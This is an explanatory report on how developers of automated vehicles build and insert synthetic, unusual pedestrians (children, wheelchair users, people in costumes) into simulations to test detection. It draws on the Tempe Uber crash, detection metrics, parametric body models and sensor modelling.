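# Synthetic pedestrians in driving simulation: testing detection with unusual people and objects

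## Why unusual pedestrians are tested in simulation

Synthetic pedestrians are computer-generated people that developers of automated vehicles insert into simulated or recorded street scenes to test whether the driving software detects them and brakes. An actor is any person, animal, vehicle or loose object placed in a scene for such a test, and the ego vehicle is the vehicle being tested. Much of the interest is in unusual actors, whose body, pose, clothing, equipment or type is rare or absent in the software's training data. Examples include someone who has fallen in the road, a wheelchair user and a person in a carnival costume.

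### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV driving under the control of Uber's software, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

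| Seconds before impact | Class the software assigned | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
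| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully on its path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software then mispredicted her path. It assigned each object a goal based on its class. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane, while it gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so each new label left it with no history from which to calculate the woman's speed. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the lane goal skewed her predicted path along the road instead of across it. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross,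 although it was not designed to give pedestrians away from a crosswalk an explicit goal of crossing.

The software planned to steer around her to the right 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The SUV was still doing 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her.

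The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. But the crash also shows how software can fail at every stage to correctly interpret an unusual combination of person and object.

Uber and Volvo each simulated the crash afterwards. Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for people crossing mid-block. It reported that the new version would have classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and prevented the crash. Volvo's own emergency braking had been inactive while Uber's software drove, so Volvo simulated how it would have responded to 20 variations of her walk. The system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.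 Both companies were evaluating their own systems. Uber's engineers tested on the one case they already knew, and Volvo's model assumed ideal sensors, which leaves out much of the difficulty of recognising her.

### From sensor data to a planned path

The public dataset nuScenes, which the company nuTonomy (later Motional) recorded in Boston and Singapore, is a good example of the data such software receives. The recording cars carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025). Cameras capture colour and shape. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points at measured distances. Radar does the same with radio waves and also helps to estimate speed. People are harder for lidar to detect than cars are. *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports fewer laser points on pedestrians,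 because a car has a larger and more reflective surface.

The detector is software that marks people and objects in this data. It learns from examples labelled by people. For nuScenes, annotators labelled two frames per second of driving, drawing a three-dimensional box around each object and assigning it one of 23 classes. A trained detector produces the same kind of box, each with a class and a confidence score. Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame, a prediction step estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses a path for the ego vehicle that avoids the objects. A controller turns that path into steering and braking.

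Engineers call this arrangement modular. End-to-end systems replace some or all of the chain with a single learned mapping from sensor data to driving decisions, as *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* explains in its review of 235 studies (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). In a modular system, a tester can check whether the detector reported the person, but a fully end-to-end system may provide no bounding boxes to inspect, leaving the tester with only the driving to judge.

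Tests can also be open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, the software processes a fixed recording, and its output doesn't change the next frame. In a closed-loop test, its braking and steering move the ego vehicle, which changes what the sensors receive next. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber's repeat of the Tempe crash as a simulation of the sensor data from the crash. Such data can show when new software recognises the woman and commands braking, but once the brakes come on, the recording no longer fits, because the recorded SUV kept going. Showing that the vehicle stops short of her requires simulating its motion and her position from that moment on.

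### Counting misses and false positives

To say that a detector missed someone, a scorer needs a rule for when a predicted box belongs to a real person. The usual rule compares the predicted box with the true box that an annotator drew or a simulator computed. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area of intersection / area of union

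Intersection over union runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. A common threshold is 0.5. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) applies both this threshold and a stricter one of 0.75 to a dataset of people with mobility aids. The miss rate is the share of actors in the scene that the detector does not report. False positives per image is the number of predicted boxes that match nobody, divided by the number of images.

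Suppose ten images contain 20 people, one of them a wheelchair user. Her true box includes the chair and measures 80 by 100 pixels. The detector draws a box of 40 by 90 pixels around her body alone, entirely inside the true one. The intersection is 3,600 pixels and the union is 8,000, so the IoU is 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5 the boxes do not match, so the scorer counts her as missed and the detector's box as a false positive. If the detector also finds 15 of the other 19 people and draws three boxes where there is no person, it has missed 5 of the 20 people, a miss rate of 25%. Those three boxes and the one around her body make 4 false positives in ten images, or 0.4 per image.

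The wheelchair user in this example shows how much the matching rule can matter, since a planner might well have braked for the smaller box. Some benchmarks measure the distance between detected and true positions instead of IoU. *nuScenes* published results for PointPillars, a lidar detector of that period. Its average precision for pedestrians (a summary of how complete and how correct the detections are) was 49.9% when a match had to lie within half a metre and 66.8% on the same data when the limit was four metres.

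Raising the confidence score that a box must reach reduces false positives but increases misses, so a miss rate is not very informative without the corresponding number of false positives. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was a response to the same trade-off at a later stage of the system.

### Why rare people need a separate test

Detectors' average scores on standard benchmarks come almost entirely from ordinary walkers. Huang and Ramanan (2017) complained in *Expecting the Unexpected* that most datasets showed people in typical walking poses on sidewalks. nuScenes is more varied than its predecessors, but the *data card nuScenes* lists 208,240 boxes around adults, compared with 2,066 around children, 503 around wheelchair users and 395 around people on personal mobility devices. There is about one wheelchair box for every 414 adult boxes. The number of individual wheelchair users is probably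 smaller than 503, because annotators labelled two frames a second and one person in view for ten seconds would account for about twenty boxes.

The benchmark built on nuScenes leaves out most of the dataset's few examples of unusual pedestrians. Its organisers merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, so children count as pedestrians, but wheelchair users, strollers, personal mobility devices and animals are not scored. A detector could miss every wheelchair user in nuScenes without lowering its official score. Liu and colleagues write that nuScenes and similar datasets do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without, which is true of the benchmark but not of the underlying labels. Some other benchmarks count riders and stationary people as pedestrians, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of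 street-scene datasets, so pedestrian scores from two benchmarks may refer to different sets of people.

None of this proves that detectors fail on unusual people. A detector that has learned heads, legs and gaits from 200,000 boxes may cope well with a wheelchair. A low score on a rare class doesn't prove it either, because rare objects often differ from common ones in other ways. *nuScenes* reports that PointPillars scored an average precision of about 1% on bicycles, among the rarest classes in the benchmark, but 30% when only boxes on roads and sidewalks were kept. The paper attributes the difference to bicycles elsewhere, which tended to be parked and half hidden. A test of whether the wheelchair itself causes a miss should compare two scenes with the same street, light, distance and direction of travel, with an ordinary walker in one and a wheelchair user in the other. Such pairs hardly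 ever occur in real traffic.

Researchers can stage some of these situations. Liu and colleagues marked off part of a university parking lot with traffic cones, mounted a camera on a four-metre pole, and recorded more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. The people in the images are graduate students who took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, and none of them uses a mobility aid in daily life. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) points out that an earlier collection of over 17,000 images shows mobility-aid users only indoors, in places such as hospitals. Neither dataset contains what a vehicle's sensors would record when approaching a wheelchair user in traffic, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve having someone lie in a live traffic lane to collect such data.

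Waiting for such encounters on the road is no better. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a statistically confident comparison with human drivers' fatality rate would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, that a software change can require new evidence, and that road tests expose other people to the failures the testers are looking for. In simulation, a dangerous scene costs little, and testers can repeat it on demand and run many copies at once. The drawback is the reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulated scene and in the corresponding real one.

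### Training, finding failures and estimating safety

Developers use synthetic pedestrians to train detectors, find failures and estimate safety, and a method that suits one use can be quite wrong for another. For training, they want many labelled examples, and some can be poor as long as the detector improves. To find failures, they search for particular actors that the software misses. A single clear, repeatable miss is useful for this purpose, but the share of misses among actors chosen for their difficulty doesn't show how often the software fails on the street. To estimate safety, developers need that frequency, so they must also know how common each kind of actor is and how closely simulated responses match real ones. The rest of this report covers finding failures and estimating safety.

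Synthetic pedestrians were used to train detectors before they were used to test them, and most of the tools come from that earlier work. Around 2010 Marin and colleagues used a game engine to generate training images of pedestrians. Pishchulin and colleagues scanned real people with eight high-definition cameras, built 3D body models from the scans, and trained detectors on a mixture of synthetic and labelled real images. In *Learning scene-specific pedestrian detectors without real data*, Hattori, Boddeti and colleagues (2015) used no real pedestrian data, because they wanted a detector for a newly installed surveillance camera in a place where nobody had yet recorded a pedestrian. They used the geometry of the scene to work out how a person would appear at each position, overlaid simulated walkers on the empty background, and trained a separate classifier for every location in the view.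 Their detectors outperformed those trained on real images from the same scene when few such images were available. The comparison is narrower than the title may suggest, since it concerns one fixed camera at a time and a shortage of real data.

Cheung, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *MixedPeds*, applied the idea to cameras on moving vehicles. They placed seven human models in nine poses into real street images, and estimated from those images where people tend to stand and how large they should appear. They matched the clothing to colours that an existing detector had found on real pedestrians, because random colouring produced pink and bright orange outfits that they considered unrealistic. That was a sensible choice for training a detector on a typical street, but someone looking for failures would want to keep the orange outfits, along with bodies and poses that no existing detector had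 detected with confidence.

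## Building an unusual person, animal or object

### Mesh, skeleton, texture and motion

To put a man in an orange carnival outfit in front of a simulated car, a tester needs an asset, a reusable 3D model that the simulator can place and animate. Its visible surface is a mesh, a net of small flat faces whose corners are called vertices. A skeleton inside the mesh has rigid bones joined in a tree, so turning the shoulder also moves the forearm and hand. A texture, a flat image wrapped around the mesh, colours the skin and clothes. An animation is a list of joint rotations over time, which an artist sets by hand or a motion-capture system records from a real person.

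Skinning ties the mesh to the skeleton. Each vertex has a weight for every bone that influences it, and its new position is the weighted average of the positions it would have if it followed each bone alone. This method, called linear blend skinning, is supported by every game engine, but it distorts the mesh at strongly bent or twisted joints. For example, a vertex on the elbow might follow the upper arm and forearm equally and lie 4 cm from the arm's axis. If the forearm twists by 180 degrees, the two bones place the vertex on opposite sides of the axis. The average of those positions lies on the axis, so the arm pinches to a point. Such errors are barely visible in an ordinary walk but may be visible when a body lies twisted on the road.

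A simulator can calculate a pedestrian's route separately from drawing the body. In *A Unified Simulation Framework for Visual and Behavioral Fidelity in Crowd Analysis*, Bisagno, Garau and colleagues (2023) describe a crowd simulator in which one program calculates each person's next position and a game engine draws a body there.

A simulator may come with few ready-made bodies. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator widely used in research, offered 22 adults and six children in the version to which *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) added wheelchair and cane users. *CARLA-BSP* (Wielgosz, 2023) built a pedestrian dataset mainly from four models: a man, a woman, a boy and a girl.

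### A body described by numbers

A parametric body model is a formula that turns a short list of numbers into a complete mesh, so nobody has to sculpt each new person. The most widely used family began with SMPL, the Skinned Multi-Person Linear model, which Loper, Mahmood and colleagues (2015), in *SMPL*, learned from 3D scans of real people. In simplified notation it has two steps:

T(β, θ) = T̄ + S(β) + P(θ)

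M(β, θ) = W(T(β, θ), J(β), θ, w)

The symbols mean the following:

- T̄ is the template, an average body in a rest pose, with 6,890 vertices.
- β is the list of shape numbers, usually ten. Each one scales a pattern in which human bodies vary, such as overall size.
- S(β) is the resulting shift of every vertex. With all ten numbers at zero, the body stays average.
- θ is the list of 72 pose numbers: three for each of 23 joints and three for the orientation of the whole body. Each group of three gives the axis of a rotation, and its length gives the angle in radians.
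- P(θ) is a further shift that corrects skinning errors and adds the bulges and folds that come with a pose. It is zero in the rest pose.
- T(β, θ) is the corrected body, still in the rest pose.
- J(β) is the set of joint positions, which depend on shape because a tall person's knees are higher up.
- w is the table of skinning weights, with at most four body parts influencing each vertex.
- W is the skinning function, which rotates the vertices around the joints, and M is the finished mesh.

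Loper and colleagues derived the shape patterns from scans of 1,700 men and 2,100 women, and the pose corrections from 1,786 scans of 40 people. Brégier, Fiche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* that the larger group's scans came from a survey of 18- to 65-year-olds in the USA, the Netherlands and Italy. The data included no children, so turning down SMPL's shape numbers produces a small adult. A child has a larger head and shorter legs relative to the trunk.

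### From a standing adult to a crouching child

One remedy is to blend two templates. *Age-Inclusive 3D Human Mesh Recovery for Action-Preserving Data Anonymization* (2025) uses a variant called SMPL-A, which replaces the adult template with

α × child template + (1 − α) × adult template

where α runs from 0 to 1 and the child template comes from a model of infants. If the adult template is 1.70 m tall and the infant one 0.65 m, an α of 0.48 gives a child of about 1.20 m. The table turns a standing adult into this child, crouching. Its values are rounded illustrations, and the rotations are about the body's left-to-right axis.

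| Quantity | Standing adult | Crouching child |
|---|---|---|
| Ten shape numbers (β) | 0 | 0 |
| Template blend (α) | 0 | 0.48 |
| Forward lean of the whole body | 0 | 0.52 (30°) |
| Each hip | 0 | −2.18 (125°) |
| Each knee | 0 | 2.18 (125°) |
| Each ankle | 0 | −0.52 (30°) |
| Height of the pelvis above the road | 0.90 m | 0.28 m |

Eight of the body's numbers change: α, the lean, and one number at each hip, knee and ankle. The arms keep the rotations that lower them from the outstretched rest pose. The figure is about 80 cm high, less than half the adult's height, so the detector gets far fewer pixels and laser points from it at the same distance.

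The SMPL formula does not include the height of the pelvis, so if the tester bends the standing child's legs without lowering the pelvis, the child hovers about 35 cm above the road. In this example, the lean, hip, knee and ankle rotations also have to add up to zero to keep the feet flat. Changing the knee alone would push the toes into the asphalt or lift them off it.

Other errors are harder to remove. Averaging an adult body and an infant body may not produce the proportions of a real six-year-old. SMPL's pose corrections, which Loper and colleagues learned from adults, do not depend on body shape, so a crouching child model has an adult's skin folds.

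Brégier and colleagues built their model, Anny, from 1,136 body shapes that artists sculpted for the open-source program MakeHuman, rather than from scans. Anny blends these shapes according to settings for age, gender, height, weight, muscle and proportions, and covers infants to elderly people. The settings have recognisable meanings, whereas SMPL's third shape number is the third strongest pattern in the scans. They adjusted the distribution of these settings to match the World Health Organization's growth standards for height and body mass index. Random bodies from SMPL-X, an extension of SMPL with a movable face and hands, averaged 172 cm, compared with worldwide averages at age 19 of 158.6 cm for women and 170.8 cm for men.

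SMPL-X fitted scans of adults slightly better than Anny (average error 1.9 mm against 2.5 mm), but Anny fitted three scans of children better (2.0 mm against 3.2 mm). Three scans are very few, but Brégier and colleagues knew of no public collection of child scans. Millimetres don't matter much for this kind of test, because one pixel covers about 2.6 cm at 30 metres in a camera image 1,600 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view. Proportions and pose matter more. Brégier and colleagues warn that Anny's settings encode the artists' preconceptions about gender, age and ethnicity, so a tester should not treat an "elderly" Anny body as a measured one.

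*SOMA* (2026) makes such models interchangeable within one animation system. Of the five it supports, only Anny covers people under 18.

### Kinds of unusual actor

An actor can be unusual in several ways, which need different modelling work and fail differently.

| What is unusual | What the builder must model | What tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Body size and age | Proportions, joint positions and a matching gait | A scaled-down adult passes for a child; the feet slide |
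| Pose | Joint rotations and the position of the whole body | Joints bend too far, limbs pass through the trunk, the body floats or sinks |
| Clothing and costume | A separate surface for the cloth, and its movement | A skirt splits and follows each leg like trousers; skin pokes through |
| Carried or ridden equipment | The object, the grip on it and their joint motion | Hands miss the handlebars; wheels slide without turning |
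| Mobility aids | The supported posture and the way person and aid move together | Legs pass through the seat; the tip of a cane hovers |
| Partial visibility | The object in front, and whatever remains visible around it | Feet vanish that should show beneath a parked car |
| Non-human kind | The animal's or object's own shape, skeleton and motion | Human motion does not fit; fur becomes a hard shell |

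Sliding feet are easy to produce by accident. If an adult's walking animation covers 1.4 m per cycle and a child's legs cover 1.0 m, a simulator that moves the child at the adult's speed drags the feet 40 cm along the road each cycle. This may not affect a detector that looks at single camera images, but it could affect software that tracks motion.

A generated body can intersect itself, with one part of the mesh passing through another. Brégier and colleagues tested for this when they generated synthetic images with Anny and discarded every body that failed. That is reasonable for typical poses, but a strict filter would tend to remove the crouching, curled-up and fallen people a tester is looking for. When a real person crouches, the calf presses against the thigh and both flatten, but a mesh without soft flesh can only represent that contact as an overlap. Allowing a small overlap where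 flesh would compress keeps these poses in the test set.

Loose clothing needs its own mesh because a coat does not move with any single limb. Anny has no clothes, so Brégier and colleagues matched each Anny body to a character from another program, HumGen3D, and took its clothes and accessories. A cloth simulation calculates how fabric hangs and swings over the moving body, which takes computing time in every frame. Some costumes are easier to model without the human surface. An inflatable dinosaur, for example, is best modelled as a dinosaur-shaped mesh with a person's legs and walk.

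Partial visibility depends on the scene as well as the pedestrian, since anyone is harder to detect behind a delivery van. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on improving driving software from its own failures, therefore lists a library of people and a library of 626 candidate vehicles for hiding a pedestrian from the approaching car.

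Animals need more new work than people because a dog or a deer has its own skeleton and gaits. The driving benchmark Fail2Drive includes animal assets. A loose object such as a mattress needs no skeleton, but if it falls off a truck, the simulator has to calculate how it bends and tumbles.

### Wheelchairs and canes

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built 28 wheelchairs and canes for the CARLA simulator. A tester can attach them to any of its pedestrians, which changes how the pedestrian looks and moves. The team set the gaits by hand and added cane techniques such as tapping and sweeping from side to side. They then recorded 72,000 images containing 25,575 cane users and 18,803 wheelchair users. nuScenes has far fewer wheelchair users.

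Mask R-CNN is a network that outlines each person in an image pixel by pixel. After training on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it had an average precision in the simulated images of 30.2 out of 100 for ordinary pedestrians, 36.0 for cane users and 8.9 for wheelchair users. Further training on simulated images raised the wheelchair score to 31.3, still about half the 62.8 for ordinary pedestrians. On 383 real images, mostly from online videos, the COCO-trained network also did worse on wheelchair users (22.5) than on other pedestrians (48.8).

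The wheelchair gap appeared in both simulated and real images. These were not paired scenes, and distance, lighting and position in the image could all differ between the groups, so the gap doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the chair. Cane users scored 69.0 in the real images, well above everyone else, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the videos mostly showing them alone and in the middle of the picture.

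When Zhang and colleagues trained the network to outline mobility aids as separate objects, it failed almost completely on canes, scoring below 1 in simulation. Ohn-Bar (2023) reported in *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* that entrants in a later competition reached up to 8%. A low score on an object as thin as a cane does not prove that a car would hit the person holding it, but the software can use a cane as a sign that the pedestrian may not have seen the car.

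The score for outlining wheelchairs fell from about 33 to 21 when the test used designs that were absent from the training images, because the network had partly learned the particular chairs it was trained on. Similarly, if a tester uses only one wheelchair model, the result applies to that chair, and another design could give a different result.

### Rare bodies and impossible ones

A body model produces a mesh for any numbers it receives, even if the resulting body is impossible. If the knee rotation in the crouching child changes sign, the shins fold forwards. Body models also cannot produce some real people. Brégier and colleagues note that all such models assume four limbs, so no setting gives a pedestrian with an amputated leg. The tester therefore needs separate checks for whether a body could exist. Joint limits rule out the backward knee. Height and weight statistics show how rare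 a body is, but the tester should not exclude a body for being rare. Anny can produce people 2.4 metres tall, and a very few real people have reached that height. Checking balance is useful for a standing pedestrian but not for a falling one.

Testing with distorted bodies can still be useful. A tester can lengthen an arm or remove the legs a little at a time until the detector stops detecting the person, which helps show which features it relies on. Real people in costumes or carrying large loads also have outlines that no bare body has. And a car should avoid a solid object a metre and a half tall even if the object looks unusual. The Tempe crash showed the danger of making a vehicle's response depend so heavily on classifying an object correctly.

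However, an impossible body never appears on a real street, so failing to detect one doesn't change how often the vehicle will miss real people. It is also unclear what counts as a miss, since human annotators might not agree that a torso with three-metre arms is a pedestrian. The distortion may also create seams or strange shading that cause detection errors unrelated to the body's shape. Developers who retrain the detector on such cases could waste effort and make it worse at detecting real people.

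Because of these objections, any reported miss rate should include only bodies that could exist. The objections matter much less when the aim is to find out what a detector depends on. If it misses an impossibly wide child, the tester can try a child of normal build in an inflated costume with the same outline. A second miss would be a real finding, because a child could wear such a costume. If the detector finds the child in the costume, the first miss probably has little practical importance.

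### Producing assets in quantity

A test of thousands of scenes needs more people than artists can sculpt. Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, start from a single full-body model with a skeleton and give it new faces. The process has four steps:

1. They train StyleGAN2, an image-generating network, on 24,000 face textures. These are photographs of faces flattened so that eyes, nose and mouth always lie in the same place.
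2. To control the result, they generate 5,000 faces and label them automatically with attributes such as "old" or "beardless". They then find the direction d in the network's internal description of a face, w, that separates faces with the attribute from those without it. The new description is w + αd, where a larger α means a stronger change (this α is unrelated to the one in SMPL-A).
3. They filter out textures with colour tints, uneven lighting or other defects.
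4. They wrap each remaining texture around a 3D face and fit it to the body, whose skeleton and animations stay the same.

The method is quick to repeat because nobody has to build a new body, although Bhowmick and colleagues give no time or cost per asset. The variety it produces is of limited use for testing detection, because the pose, build and clothes stay the same and a face 15 cm wide covers only about six pixels at 30 metres in the camera described earlier. The faces also tend to be ordinary. Only 35 of the training textures came from people aged 71 to 80, and the method pulls each new face towards the average one to prevent distortion.

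Bhowmick and colleagues' evidence is about training. Adding 6,000 synthetic images to 6,000 real ones from KITTI, a German street dataset, raised a camera detector's average precision on KITTI from 88.0% to 91.7%. They credit the diversity of the data rather than its amount, but they did not compare their varied faces with the same number of images of one face. When they kept the total at 6,000 images and made half of them synthetic, the score on KITTI fell to 45.1%, although the score on a different real dataset rose from 11.1% to 18.4%.

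*Asset Harvester* (2026) builds its pedestrians from vehicle recordings of real roads. An image-editing model is instructed to redraw the recorded person in a neutral stance, upright, with the legs shoulder-width apart and the arms held out to the sides about 30 degrees below horizontal. A second stage generates a 3D model from the edited image, other software fits a skeleton, and a motion generator supplies new movements. A developer could use this method to recreate a strangely dressed person whom the fleet has recorded only once. It suits unusual poses less well, because a wheelchair user or someone lying in the road would be redrawn standing.

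Scanning real people gives more varied bodies and clothes. The library in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* has 2,545 adults, nearly all from one collection of scans. It has only eight children, two at each of four heights from 1.10 to 1.40 m, and no toddlers. The adults all move with walking poses taken from pedestrians in nuScenes, and nobody in the library crawls or falls.

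Some methods add people to images without building a 3D model. *Artificial Dummies for Urban Dataset Augmentation* (Vobecký, Hurych and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that generates people in street images, with separate control over pose, appearance and background. The generated images improved the log-average miss rate of a night-time detector by 17% when only daytime training data was available. However, the generated people have no depth or far side, so they cannot supply lidar data or stay consistent as the ego vehicle drives past.

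To build an unusual pedestrian, it makes sense to start with a body model that covers the right ages, set the pose directly, then add clothes and equipment, and leave new faces until last.

### What each sensor needs from a surface

A mesh and a colour texture are enough for a simple daylight camera image. A convincing image also requires roughness and shininess values for each surface, because wet nylon and dry wool of the same colour look different in low sun.

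Reflective clothing needs special treatment in night scenes. Ordinary cloth scatters headlight beams in all directions, but the strips on a safety vest are retroreflective, which means they send most of the light back towards its source. Their brightness depends on the angle between the headlights and the camera as seen from the vest. With a camera 60 cm above the headlights, this angle is about 0.6 degrees at 60 metres and 2.3 degrees at 15 metres, and the returned light drops steeply as the angle widens between those values. A tester who paints the strips light grey will make them far too dim at a distance. The strips' brightness matters for braking as well as for appearance, and researchers have tested this by dressing physical dummies in reflective clothing.

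Lidar uses infrared light, commonly at 905 or 1,550 nanometres, so the colour texture is a poor guide to what it measures. Depending on the dye, a black cotton jacket can be bright at 905 nanometres. Water absorbs strongly at 1,550 nanometres, so wet clothes are darker at that wavelength. A surface that is dark in infrared may return too little light to register at long range, while a retroreflective strip can overload the receiver. The asset therefore needs an infrared reflectance for each material. A simulator that calculates the strength of the return from distance alone will miss these effects.

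For lidar, shape matters more than surface texture. If a lidar takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees, neighbouring points are about 10 cm apart at 30 metres, so many beams will miss a wheelchair's 2.5 cm tubing. Modelling the chair as a solid block makes it much easier to detect, while new face textures leave the measured shape unchanged. Bhowmick and colleagues found that synthetic lidar data lowered a detector's average precision from 48.0% to about 45% on KITTI and from 34.4% to 27.5% on another real dataset. They attribute this to differences in sensor geometry and point density, which more lifelike skin would not have changed.

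Radar waves pass through most clothing and reflect from the body and from metal, so the simulator needs the electrical properties of these materials. It also needs correct motion, because radar measures speed. On a rolling wheelchair, the top of each wheel moves at twice the speed of the chair, while the point touching the road is momentarily still. If the simulated wheels slide without turning, the chair looks the same from a distance, but the radar signal lacks this range of speeds.

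## Placing the actor in a scene

Testers must place a finished asset in a street scene before they can test whether a vehicle detects it. They can do this in four ways, which differ in how much of the scene comes from a real recording.

| Method | What the tester supplies | What the driving software receives | What comes from a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine | An asset, a virtual town, a position and a route | Simulated readings from any sensor | Nothing |
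| Compositing | An asset, a recording and the calibration of its sensors | The recording with one actor added | Everything except the actor |
| Neural reconstruction | An asset and a 3D scene learned from a recording | New views of the recorded street with the actor in it | The appearance of the street near the recorded route |
| Generative model | A text prompt, usually with an image or a map of the scene | Generated images, sometimes with lidar data | Anything from most of the image to nothing |

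### Spawning in a virtual town

In a game-engine simulator such as CARLA, the tester loads a virtual town, chooses an asset and spawns it, which means creating a copy at a given position and heading. The spawn fails if another object already occupies the space. The tester then sets the actor's speed and direction, or leaves both to a built-in controller that walks pedestrians along permitted paths. At each time step the simulator moves the actors and the ego vehicle, then renders what the vehicle's sensors would receive. It also outputs the true position and outline of every actor.

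Paired scenes are easiest to make this way, because the tester can swap one asset for another and leave the rest of the script unchanged. Closed-loop tests are also straightforward, because the simulator can render the town from wherever the driving software steers the ego vehicle.

Many placement errors come from defaults that suit ordinary pedestrians. If an asset's reference point is at the hips and the tester places it at road height, the legs end up under the asphalt. The built-in controller keeps people on sidewalks and crossings, so someone lying in a traffic lane needs a separate script. The simulator's ground-truth bounding box may also be sized for a standing adult. If the tester has attached a wheelchair, the test could count a correct box around both person and chair as a miss.

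The virtual town can cause misses too. *R3D2* (Ljungbergh, Taveira and colleagues, 2025) notes that environments and assets for simulators like CARLA take a lot of work to create and often still differ from real sensor data. A detector trained on real streets may therefore do badly in such a town no matter who is crossing. The tester should first put an ordinary walker in the same spot. If the detector misses that walker as well, the carnival costume probably didn't cause the miss.

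### Compositing into a camera recording

Compositing avoids the artificial town by adding the actor to a real recording. To make the actor the right size, the tester renders it with a virtual camera that has the same position, direction and lens as the real one. Suppose a point on the actor lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. Ignoring lens distortion, it appears in the image at

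u = f × X / Z + c<sub>x</sub>

v = f × Y / Z + c<sub>y</sub>

Here u is the pixel column, v is the pixel row, c<sub>x</sub> and c<sub>y</sub> mark the centre of the image, and f is the focal length in pixels. The camera used as an example in the previous section is 1,600 pixels wide and has a 70-degree field of view, so f is 800 / tan 35°, or about 1,143 pixels. The head and feet of a standing child are equally far ahead, so a child 1.2 metres tall at 30 metres has a height in the image of

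1,143 × 1.2 / 30 ≈ 46 pixels

The same child is 91 pixels tall at 15 metres and 23 pixels tall at 60 metres.

The formula also determines where the feet go in the image. If the camera is level and 1.5 metres above a flat road, the feet of the child at 30 metres are 57 rows below the centre of the image. At 20 metres they would be 86 rows below it. If a tester moves the 46-pixel child down by 29 rows without enlarging her, she will appear to stand 20 metres away and be only 80 cm tall. Missing her would then be little evidence of how well the detector finds children of normal size.

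Next, the tester has to work out which parts of the actor are hidden. The actor should be visible only at pixels where it is closer to the camera than the recorded scene. Lidar gives accurate distances, but only at scattered points. Neural networks can estimate the depth of every pixel in a photograph, but usually without a reliable scale. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark of how driving models respond to sudden hazards, combines the two by finding the scale and offset that make the estimated depths match the lidar. It hides part of an inserted object only where lidar points confirm that something real is in front.

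A manual check of 100 of these views found no occlusion errors, which puts the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. The check covered only views with at least 500 visible pixels of the object. Our 46-pixel child would probably fall below that limit, as would many people mostly hidden behind a car.

Lighting is harder to match than size. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, the child casts a shadow about 2.1 metres long, and the tester has to darken that part of the recorded road. On a cloudy day she needs only a soft dark patch around her feet, but without it she seems to float. A child who is lit as if in direct sun but placed in the shadow of a building is brighter than everything around her and may be unrealistically easy to detect.

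Savkin, Lapotre and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, automated much of this process for Cityscapes, a dataset of street images mostly from German cities. The preprint is from 2025, but Savkin and colleagues published a conference version in 2020, so the technique is older than it looks. It works as follows:

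1. They calculate depth from the two images of a stereo camera and convert it into a cloud of 3D points.
2. They identify the ground and remove stray points. The remaining road and sidewalk become a "spawn map" of places where a pedestrian could stand.
3. They put all the other points into a "collision map". Each new pedestrian also goes into this map, so the next one can't overlap with it.
4. They render the pedestrian with a virtual camera matched to the real one and blend the result into the photograph.
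5. They use a neural network to adjust the lighting and appearance.

The network in the last step learns by adversarial training, in which a generator edits the image and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish edited images from real ones. Savkin and colleagues found that the generator could erase the added pedestrians, because the edited images contained more people than the real ones and erasing them made the images look more typical. In a detection test, the label would still mark a person where each erased pedestrian had been, and the scorer would count a miss even though there was nobody to detect.

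To fix this, they used two discriminators. One receives only the pedestrian pixels and the other only the remaining pixels, so neither can penalise the image for containing too many people. They also reduced the weight of the non-pedestrian pixels in training, because these make up about 95% of the data.

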